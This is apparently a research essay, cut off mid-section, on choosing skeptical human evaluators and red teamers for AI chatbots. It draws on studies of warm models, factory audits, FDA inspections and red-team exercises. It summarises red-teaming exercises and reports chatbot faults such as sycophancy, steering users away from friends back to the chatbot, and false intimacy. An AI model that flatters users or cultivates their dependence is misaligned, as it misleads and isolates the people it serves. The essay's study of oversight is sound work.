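| Cultivated dependence | Whether the user mentions friends or a therapist | The model steers the user back to itself |
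| False intimacy | How long the user has known the model | Complete strangers hear that they have a special bond |

Confirming a pattern does not prove harm. To test whether expressions of sadness keep people talking, the developer could remove those expressions from a random half of replies to goodbyes in a consenting test group, then compare how many people stay with and without them.

Sometimes evaluators can't say what caused their unease. Colleagues can then read the conversation separately and mark anything that bothers them. If several mark the same sentence, the developer can remove it and show both versions to new readers, without telling them which is the original. If the new readers find the two equally unsettling, the cause is probably somewhere else in the reply.

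The developer should also record the suspicions that were not confirmed, to learn how often each evaluator's unease leads to a confirmed pattern. If 8 of one evaluator's 20 suspicions prove correct and only 2 of another's 20, that is a better reason to rely on the first evaluator's unease than any measure of temperament could give. However, the record would not show which problems either evaluator had missed.

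## Does rapport make evaluators less watchful?

After weeks of talking to a friendly chatbot or meeting the people who built it, even an evaluator with a good record of finding faults may develop rapport with them and stop looking as hard for problems. If rapport makes people less watchful, a developer who recruits skeptics also has to consider how long they will stay skeptical.

People often confuse three claims about friendly chatbots: that they make more mistakes, that users trust them more, and that users check them less. Any of these could be true without the others, and only the last concerns watchfulness. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly distinguish between doubting, checking and relying on an answer in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle false answers. They class all 18 studies they list as examining reliance, but only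 six as examining checking and two as examining skepticism.

### Friendlier models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five language models friendlier and tested whether they became less accurate. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warmer models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

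The abstract reports that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

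Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten replies, therefore probably caused the warm models' extra mistakes. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

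The experiment measured models' accuracy and did not test how carefully people check the models' answers. But it suggests that wary evaluators could miss some faults because of how they talk to a chatbot. An evaluator who treats it like an exam candidate will probably never tell it that they are sad, and so will see fewer of its mistakes than an unhappy user who confides in it.

### Warmth adds a little trust

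In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, hold more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the warmest version about 0.6 points more than the least warm one. Competence made a much bigger difference, of 2.3 points.

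Nearly all the effect of warmth appeared between minimal and medium warmth. This may be why *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found no clear effect of warmth on trust among 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so emojis and praise may have added little.

For the other 57 people in their study, Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy in the chatbot. Trust rose by about 0.5 points when the chatbot showed that it understood a person's feelings, but did not detectably change when the chatbot seemed to share them. The researchers did not measure whether anyone checked what the chatbot said.

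### Do people check a friendly chatbot less?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and answers from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

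Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked. Personal habit mattered far more, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. With so many people at the extremes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

But people were more likely to accept the warm chatbot's wrong answers. The researchers estimated that someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, though not quite statistically significant. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. In signal detection terms, they had a higher criterion for objecting, but were not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

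In this experiment, people who trusted chatbots less checked more. They did better when the chatbot was wrong but worse when it was right, and trust made no clear difference to accuracy across all six questions. By contrast, in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where most of the scored claims were wrong, people with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when checking might already have lowered it. They also chose questions on which online sources conflict, which may be why visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate.

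Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts had recommended. A chatbot then argued against the experts in a warm or neutral tone, with or without references to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In each version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor the personal references detectably changed how many switched. Because the budget question had no right answer, the experiment shows how readily people defer to a chatbot but not how well they watch for its mistakes.

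Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite tone can make people more careful. They gave students a hard 30-question quiz with help from a simulated chatbot that was wrong on nine of the questions. The chatbot was neutral with 68 students and polite with 52. Students with the polite chatbot accepted fewer of its wrong answers and only slightly fewer of its right ones. By the researchers' measures, they were modestly better at telling true answers from false ones and more cautious about accepting answers.

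Pak and colleagues report acceptance rates for wrong answers of 20% in the polite group and 25% in the neutral group, but these are probably percentages of all 30 questions, not of the nine wrong answers. If the polite group had accepted 20% of the nine wrong answers and 62% of the right ones, its average score would have been at most about 67%, but it was 69%. More likely, the polite group accepted about six of the nine wrong answers and the neutral group seven or eight. On that reading, politeness still helped, with sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 in the polite group and 0.4 in the neutral one, but both groups missed most of the errors.

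The polite answers may have drawn attention because they sounded odd. The researchers had a chatbot produce them by adding phrases such as "with respect" and writing less conversationally. One false answer, about a supposedly forgotten architect of Hearst Castle, ended with the claim that his contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which could make a reader suspicious. The polite group also found the quiz more mentally demanding and did not trust the chatbot any more than the neutral group did.

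These experiments tested a friendly or polite tone over a few questions or exchanges, so they can't show what happens when an evaluator works with the same chatbot for weeks and grows fond of it.

### Expecting kindness or manipulation

Evaluators' beliefs about a chatbot can change how it behaves toward them. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an experiment in which 300 people assessed a chatbot as a source of mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told some that it had no motives, some that it was caring, and some that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. Only these descriptions differed between the groups, yet most people in each group reported an experience that matched what they had been told.

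Half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used ELIZA, a much older program that follows fixed rules. Expectations made a difference only with GPT-3. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, suggests a feedback loop in which people who expected a caring chatbot were more positive towards it and received more positive replies, while people who expected manipulation were more negative and received more negative replies.

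If this is right, skeptical and comfortable evaluators who chat freely with the same model will see different outputs. The skeptics may provoke hostile replies that few users would get, and miss the flattery that friendlier people get. To find out whether skeptics also judge differently, a developer would need both groups to rate the same saved conversations. However, the researchers created these expectations just before the conversation, and people with a lasting distrust of AI may talk to chatbots differently.

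### Auditors who return to the same factory

The effects of longer contact are easier to study in human inspection. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether factories that supplied large brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and emergency exits. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 per audit instead of the average 6.5.

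Returning auditors always come to a later audit, and factories tend to fix problems between audits. Auditors reported about 2.8 fewer violations at the fourth audit than at the first. A simple comparison of returning and new auditors would have been misleading, so Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many it had already had, among other things. The company told them it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send familiar auditors to factories that had improved.

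Several other features of an audit made a similar or larger difference:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | +0.14 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly +0.5 |

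A developer who wants more problems reported might therefore gain as much from changing who pays the evaluators, or training them better, as from replacing familiar ones.

Returning auditors report less, possibly because they become friendly with the managers and give them the benefit of the doubt, or because they look mainly at whatever they looked at last time. Managers may also learn what a particular auditor cares about and fix only that. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to avoid the faults that its regular evaluators complain about. Those evaluators would then find fewer faults even if they were as watchful as ever, while newcomers might find others.

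Fewer reports could also reflect better judgment. Short and colleagues cite research in which experienced government inspectors left out violations they considered unimportant. An auditor who knows a factory well might do the same.

### What product recalls add

A count of violations can't show which explanation is right, because it comes from the same auditors whose watchfulness is in question. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, instead checked which US medical-device plants had to recall products after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

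The result of an investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted later recalls well, but the results became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Regardless of what the inspection had found, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

Ball explains in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a fall in violations may mean a plant has improved, whereas recalls are "hard to manipulate". If plants were getting better between visits, the risk of recalls should have fallen. Recalls are still an imperfect measure, because someone has to notice a defect and decide to act on it.

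The figure for third visits is based on few inspections. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts 3,197 first visits by an investigator to a plant and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits.

The investigators' findings became a worse guide to recalls, which is better evidence of fading attention than the rise in recalls itself. Recalls may have risen without the investigators becoming less watchful. Siemsen suggested that familiarity with a returning investigator lets the plant relax its own standards. The FDA may also have sent the same people back to plants with complicated products or a history of trouble, which would have had more recalls anyway. Neither explanation easily accounts for the findings becoming less predictive.

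An AI developer could make a similar comparison by recording the problems found after each release. If more of them are in areas that returning evaluators had approved than in areas that new evaluators had approved, familiarity may be part of the reason. The developer would need to assign evaluators to areas at random, so that the returning ones did not get the hardest work.

### Would rotation work as well as recruiting skeptics?

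If contact makes evaluators less watchful, it may affect skeptics too. No study appears to have followed skeptical and comfortable evaluators of AI long enough to find out. In their experiment tracking people's checking, Yazan and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33). Use may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more.

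Suppose skeptics catch 80% of a chatbot's faults in their first month, comfortable evaluators catch 60%, and both rates fall by five percentage points a month. The original skeptics would do better until the fifth month, when they would catch no more than newly recruited comfortable evaluators. A developer who planned to keep the same panel for a year would therefore gain more from replacing people regularly than from choosing skeptics. The case for recruiting skeptics is much stronger if their rate falls more slowly than other evaluators' or doesn't fall at all.

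Rotating evaluators has an advantage over selecting skeptical ones because a developer doesn't have to identify the skeptics first. It may also be cheap. INFORMS reports an estimate that the FDA could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20% of the total, by never sending an investigator to the same plant twice, at an extra travel cost of $800,000, or about $8,000 per recall prevented.

This estimate looks optimistic because two thirds of the inspections were already first visits. If plants were otherwise equally likely to have recalls, and visits after the third carried the same extra risk as third visits, ending all repeat visits would prevent only about 8% of recalls. To prevent 20%, recalls would have to be concentrated at the plants that investigators revisited. Rotation would also prevent fewer recalls if the FDA was sending investigators back to plants that were riskier to begin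 with.

The main drawback of rotating AI evaluators is lost knowledge. OpenAI's testers may have noticed the change in GPT-4o's tone because they could compare it with earlier versions, which a newcomer could not have done. New evaluators also need time to learn what a model can do and where it tends to fail, and the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study show how much experience can help.

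A developer can keep some of this knowledge by moving experienced evaluators between systems instead of replacing them with beginners. FDA investigators visiting a plant for the first time may already have inspected others. In the factory audits, teams whose longest-serving member had more years at the company reported more violations, though each extra year added less. An evaluator who has spent a year testing one chatbot could likewise bring useful skills to another without being attached to it.

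Comparing a new version of a model with an old one still requires some people who know both. Adding a newcomer to their team may not keep it watchful, because Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar with a factory if even one member had been there before. A developer could instead have newcomers test the model and file their reports before talking to the returning evaluators.

The developer could also give newcomers and returning evaluators the same set of seeded faults and sound outputs every few months. If the returning evaluators catch fewer faults and raise just as many false alarms, they have become worse at the job, and the developer should move them to another system. If they catch as many faults with fewer false alarms, they have learned to judge the system better, and replacing them would be a mistake.

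## Does who sits on a red team change what it finds?

Red teamers choose what to ask a system, so choosing different people could change which faults appear. In the best comparison available, red teamers who belonged to the group under attack were no better than others at provoking the fault they were looking for. But people from that group flagged more of the resulting conversations than others did.

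### A fault nobody looks for

When several raters judge the same answers, one can catch what another misses. But a red team can't find a fault if none of its members asks a question that would reveal it. Someone has to raise the subject, get the system to go wrong and recognise the mistake.

Suppose a chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and each of ten general testers has a 2% chance of asking about evictions. The chance that at least one of them asks is about 18%. Teaching all ten to recognise the mistake can't raise the team's chance of finding it above 18% unless it also changes what they ask. If the team adds a housing lawyer who always asks about evictions, someone who knows the law will see the answer.

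A tester's worries might have the same effect as the lawyer's knowledge. Someone uneasy about artificial friends might tell a chatbot that they are lonely, which a tester worried about hackers would probably never do. Developers restrict these choices when they assign testers a subject. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues from simulations with AI attackers that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

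### Matching people to the group under attack

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) directly tested the effect of belonging to the group an attack targets. They had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and try to make it break a rule. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining a rule, a type of use and how hard to push. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group carried out about half of these attacks, and other people carried out the rest.

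Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and non-members in 29%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Members got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% of conversations and non-members in 35%, which was not statistically significant either. If both measures cover the same conversations, members got it to break only rules other than the assigned one in 15% of them, and non-members in 6%. That would suggest that members found faults they had not been assigned to look for, but Weidinger and colleagues do not report testing this difference.

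The experiment suggests that a developer who knows which harm to look for gains little from matching attackers to it. It provides little evidence about where people would look on their own, because the instructions specified the rule and the group.

Matching made a clearer difference to judging. Annotators who belonged to the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other annotators. Most of the gap came from hate speech (50% against 41%). For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance. Only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both groups, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations.

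Members may have been stricter than non-members, but the written explanations suggest that the two groups also objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Non-members seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass, and more likely to accept a disclaimer as sufficient. A developer who replaced non-members with members would therefore gain some objections and lose others. Weidinger and colleagues based this comparison on reading a sample of the explanations, and they give no counts. They also had no answer key, so they can't show which group was right.

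### Where red teams look when they can choose

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with those from two earlier exercises, one published by Anthropic in 2022 and the other a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. They added real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour, then sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by subject. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for five of the clusters.

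| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Account passwords and security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

The exercises also had different instructions, models and dates, so these figures can't show that team membership caused the differences. STAR's concentration on bias follows from its instructions, and its red teamers could not upload documents, which may account for part of the last row. But all three red teams hardly tested requests for advice, which made up nearly a third of the conversations users flagged. A skeptical evaluator who asks ordinary questions and checks the answers might cover such requests better than a hostile one who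 tries to make the chatbot say something terrible.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise in which Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly and mostly let them choose the subject. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, or some 620 each, while the others averaged about 28. If Anthropic had added 30 skeptics who also averaged 28 attempts, they would have contributed only about 2% of the total. A developer who wants skeptics to influence what a red team finds therefore has to consider how many attempts each person makes, as well as how many skeptics it recruits.

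Some workers were also much better than others at provoking harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues could not test whether workers' backgrounds contributed to this difference, because they had collected the data anonymously. The pool was narrow in any case, since 94 of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey were White and only one was Hispanic.

The workers left obvious gaps. None of them tested whether the models would write harmful code, although the models were trained partly on computer programs. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff provoked a kind of failure that did not appear in the workers' data. The pay scheme may also have narrowed the search, because workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by asking for one insult after another with only a word or two changed.

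To protect the workers, Ganguli and colleagues encouraged them to choose subjects within their tolerance for risk. This may have steered people away from the subjects that upset them most. Self-harm and child abuse were among the less common subjects, though the researchers did not establish why. An uneasy evaluator who is free to choose might likewise avoid the behaviour the developer recruited them to examine.

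### What clinicians and affected people notice

People who know a field can notice omissions, as the housing lawyer did with the filing deadline, and can also tell which everyday situations are worth testing. For example, a lawyer knows which detail of a tenant's story changes the advice, and a clinician knows which symptoms make a routine recommendation unsafe. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of law, ethics, history and culture.

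For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to test ChatGPT on realistic medical cases. They collected 376 prompts and ran each on four versions, the newest being GPT-4o. Reviewers with medical training judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. About half of the inappropriate answers contained false information, a third were biased, 24% could have harmed a patient and 10% breached privacy.

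In one case, a psychiatrist wanted to encourage a patient to refill a prescription, but the patient's assistant answered the phone. ChatGPT wrote a warm, encouraging script that disclosed the patient's depression to the assistant. Someone judging the script by its tone might well have approved it, but a clinician would recognise a breach of confidentiality.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop in which 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, found 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. One prompt asked the model to act as a joint replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old with knee pain. The model's answer favoured replacing the knee, although her symptoms pointed to conditions that the operation would not treat.

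Both groups tested models that were already available, so the developers had either missed these faults in their own tests or released the models despite finding them. But neither exercise shows that clinicians found more than other people would have. Chang and colleagues compare versions of ChatGPT rather than kinds of tester, and Balazadeh and colleagues put at least one clinician in every group. People without medical knowledge could have recognised some of the faults. For example, when one group uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, the model described a significant improvement. A clinician may have been more likely to think of that test, though.

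Balazadeh and colleagues also recorded only the failures, so nobody can calculate how often the models failed. Many of the failures did not recur when the researchers repeated the prompts two to four months later, sometimes even on the same model.

Experts can miss problems too. *MedRiskEval* (2025) points out that both exercises took the expert's perspective. A patient may leave out the symptom a doctor would mention first, and get a worse answer than any the doctors saw. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed someone who had worked on an AI therapy product with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them.

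People directly affected by a harm may notice problems that experts and general testers miss. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans assume that people from these universities are less capable than graduates of universities in the capital. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

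Much of what participants objected to was not openly insulting. The most common fault was an unstated assumption that regional graduates are inferior, followed by describing discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants also considered it harmful when a chatbot told people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, advice that an outsider could easily mistake for encouragement.

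Participants used their unease to guide their search, pressing further when a reply felt like a past experience of discrimination. This is fairly direct evidence that discomfort can affect where a red teamer looks, but their discomfort came from knowing a particular prejudice well, not from disliking humanlike machines. Many also set their discomfort aside and rated replies based on statistics as safe, because they thought they should put objectivity ahead of their feelings.

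Participants with higher "bias detection sensitivity" recorded more successful attempts (a correlation of 0.49). However, participants judged their own success, so the more sensitive ones may have had a lower threshold for calling a reply harmful. Kim and colleagues didn't give outsiders the same task, so they can't show which faults only insiders would have found.

The work also raised the participants' distress by about one standard deviation, and five of the 20 reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Kim and colleagues had already turned away seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma. A developer recruiting people for their unease may likewise have to exclude those who react most strongly.

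### Knowing a field and opposing AI in it

None of these exercises selected people for opposing the use of AI, so none recruited domain adversaries in the full sense. Balazadeh and colleagues asked participants to think of ways a chatbot could help with clinical work and to use it as a well-meaning doctor would. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants relied heavily on AI in daily life and became more critical of it only after the session.

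Experts who oppose an AI system could test it more persistently than experts who like it. A housing lawyer who likes chatbots and one who opposes them can both notice that an answer omits a filing deadline. But after 40 good answers, the lawyer who likes chatbots may conclude that the system works, while the one who opposes them has a reason to keep testing and ask about a tenant with a disability or an unusual lease. An opponent outside the company may also have less to lose by reporting what they find.

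The same motive could lead the opponent to call a trivial omission dangerous, especially if the chatbot threatens their income. An opponent who doesn't know housing law could be worse, since they might overlook the missing deadline and complain about the chatbot's tone instead.

To separate the effect of expertise from that of attitude, a researcher could recruit supporters and opponents of automated legal advice, with lawyers and non-lawyers in each group, and let them choose their own questions. Other lawyers, without knowing who had reported what, would decide which faults were real and how serious they were. A developer would have a reason to recruit opponents if the opposed lawyers found serious faults on subjects that the supportive lawyers never raised. If both groups of lawyers found much the same faults, it would be enough to recruit for expertise.

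### How organisers choose red teamers

Published descriptions of red teams mention expertise, residence, background and past performance. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, consisted of experts in particular fields. That team considered copyright and trademarks, which Anthropic's crowdworkers did not. But an image generator raises different questions from a text generator, so this isn't a fair comparison of experts with crowdworkers.

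*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in 2024. The first, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, but the organisers specifically invited people working in AI, security, software, data science, ethics, law and policy. The 457 participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide.

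The organisers chose red teamers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covered nine countries and languages and looked for cultural bias. Kennedy and colleagues do not list trust in AI, skepticism or unease among the selection criteria for any of the exercises.

Open enrolment prevents a developer from keeping critics out, but the volunteers may be people who enjoy outwitting a chatbot. Choosing the highest scorers could narrow the group further. In the first exercise, participants tried to cause as many violations as possible. If every violation earned the same score, someone who extracted 40 spoilers would qualify ahead of someone who found one meal plan that could kill a child with a nut allergy. Kennedy and colleagues report that the selected team came from a broad range of backgrounds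 and disciplines, but they do not compare its findings with what a randomly selected team would have found.

### Spectacle and agreeable critics

One objection to recruiting opponents is that they may look for whatever would embarrass the company most. A shocking screenshot attracts more attention than an answer that gets a deadline slightly wrong, even if the wrong deadline harms more people. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), red teaming already tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. Hostile testers could increase the focus on controversial risks.

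Testers who are not hostile also look for spectacular failures. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues had tested an AI weather service. The team got it to report invented disasters and added entertaining details, and managers considered using the results to promote the product on social media. A developer can discourage this by requiring testers to show that a fault could arise in ordinary use, as Balazadeh and colleagues did with their clinical cases. An opponent of automated legal advice, for example, would then have to get a bad answer to a question that a real tenant might ask.

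The opposite risk is that organisations choose critics who won't cause much trouble, or stop those who do. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. One described a test of a weather service, whose managers eventually ordered the red team to stop its attacks and, the interviewee said, wanted the defenders to win. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that letting the defenders win would avoid trouble later.

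The red teamers often had little power to resist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some could report only certain faults. One expert received a government-approved list of several thousand sensitive terms and tested whether the system would repeat them, so a harmful answer that used none of those terms fell outside the task.

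One interviewee said that men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A company that keeps only people who can tolerate the material loses those whose reactions might have revealed a problem, though it also has good reason not to make distressed people continue.

These are the accounts of a few people, many of them recruited through other interviewees, so they can't show how common such pressure is. Ren and colleagues also did not compare the faults found by teams under more and less pressure. To stop a company from inviting only agreeable critics, an outside body could choose some of the red team's members. That body would also need the power to keep the tests going, because managers can stop a red team even if they did not choose it.

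## Can a questionnaire pick out evaluators who will act skeptically?

The easiest way for a developer or outside body to look for skeptics for a panel is to ask candidates what they think of AI, and psychologists have written questionnaires that measure such attitudes consistently. It is much less certain that people who give skeptical answers will act skeptically at work. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, have been trying to measure skepticism for decades, and their questionnaires have a mixed record.

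### What the questionnaires ask

The scale that Beck and colleagues used to compare people with more and less favourable attitudes to AI has only six items. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, tested it on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. The answers fitted a single dimension running from unfavourable to favourable.

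Two longer scales measure similar attitudes. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) tested a scale of 12 positive and 8 negative statements on 304 people in the UK. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) introduced the ATTARI-12, which has four statements each about beliefs, feelings and behaviour.

The usual questionnaire for unease is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. Its 14 statements cover dealing with robots, robots' influence on society and robots with emotions (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction*). *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) adapted the scale into a Polish version about AI, leaving out a statement about standing in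 front of a robot.

| Scale | A statement from it, paraphrased | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| General Attitudes scale, positive half | I would like to use AI in my job | 0.88 |
| General Attitudes scale, negative half | AI systems make a lot of mistakes | 0.82 |
| ATTARI-12 | AI causes more problems than it solves | 0.93 |
| Robot scale adapted to AI, dealing with AI | A job that made me use AI would make me uneasy | 0.83 |
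| Robot scale adapted to AI, humanlike AI | I would be uneasy if AI really had emotions | 0.73 |

The last two statements come from the original robot scale, with "AI" in place of "robots". Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a person's answers to the statements agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Attitudes to AI also seem fairly stable. When 150 German students took the ATTARI-12 twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

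A consistent scale can still measure something other than what the developer needs. The statement closest to this kind of skepticism is that AI makes a lot of mistakes. In Schepman and Rodway's data, it had the weakest link to the rest of the negative half (a loading of 0.31, compared with 0.85 for finding AI sinister). The attitude that the negative half measures accounted for only about 10% of the variation in people's answers to it. Someone can find AI sinister because it works so well. A developer looking for people who expect errors should therefore read the answers to the statement about mistakes separately.

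Scales that ask about behaviour have a different problem. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* lists the ATTARI-12's statements, two of which are about preferring or choosing technology without AI. A developer who recruits the lowest scorers will therefore get many people who avoid AI. In Russell and colleagues' study, readers who seldom used AI could hardly recognise its writing.

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire measures how readily people see minds in things that are not human. The children's version includes a question about whether a computer thinks for itself (HRI Scale Database, *IDAQ-CF*, 2025). A high score doesn't identify an uneasy evaluator, because someone who readily sees a mind in a chatbot may be disturbed by it or may confide in it. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) reports that scores predict how much trust and responsibility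 people place in an agent and how much moral concern they have for it.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a newer 13-item scale that covers checking more directly. The items on verifying AI answers have an alpha of 0.90. This scale may be closer to what a developer wants than a measure of general dislike of AI, but it still relies on people to report how careful they are. Checking doesn't guarantee better judgment either, since Yazan and colleagues found that visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate.

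### Neutral skepticism and presumptive doubt

Auditors have a professional duty to be skeptical, but they have never agreed on what skepticism is. *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009) traces the term "professional skepticism" in US auditing standards to 1977. The thesis also cites an analysis that found too little skepticism in 60% of the fraud-related cases it examined, all brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

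An auditor's skepticism can be understood as either neutrality or presumptive doubt. Suppose a company's sales have jumped and its managers credit a new customer. A neutral auditor suspends judgment, while one with presumptive doubt expects the explanation to be wrong or dishonest until evidence shows otherwise. Both may ask for the customer's contract, but they will probably disagree when the evidence is thin, because the doubter already leans towards disbelieving the managers.

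The most widely used measure in auditing is the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, which mostly reflects the neutral view. Its 30 items cover, among other things, whether people wait for more information before deciding and how readily they accept what others tell them. To measure presumptive doubt, researchers often use a questionnaire about trust in other people and reverse the scores, so that low trust counts as high skepticism.

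Quadackers, Groot and Wright compared the two kinds of skepticism in a 2014 experiment. Presumptive doubt predicted auditors' skeptical judgments better than neutrality did, according to a research summary that Tammie Schaefer and Joseph Brazel wrote for the International Federation of Accountants. The judgments included how auditors assessed management's explanation and how likely they thought fraud was. In the earlier thesis, too, low trust in other people was the best predictor.

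Unsurprisingly, people who distrust others think fraud more likely. The result is about how suspicious auditors were, so it doesn't show that the doubters were better at telling honest companies from dishonest ones. A developer who selects for presumptive doubt could easily get evaluators like B, who has a lower criterion than A but no greater sensitivity.

Quadackers also found that trust rose with seniority, yet partners, the most senior auditors, made the most skeptical judgments. A firm that chose auditors for their low trust scores would have rejected many of those who judged most skeptically. Partners may have learned to doubt accounts without distrusting people. An experienced evaluator could similarly like AI and still check every citation.

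### Does the trait predict the behaviour?

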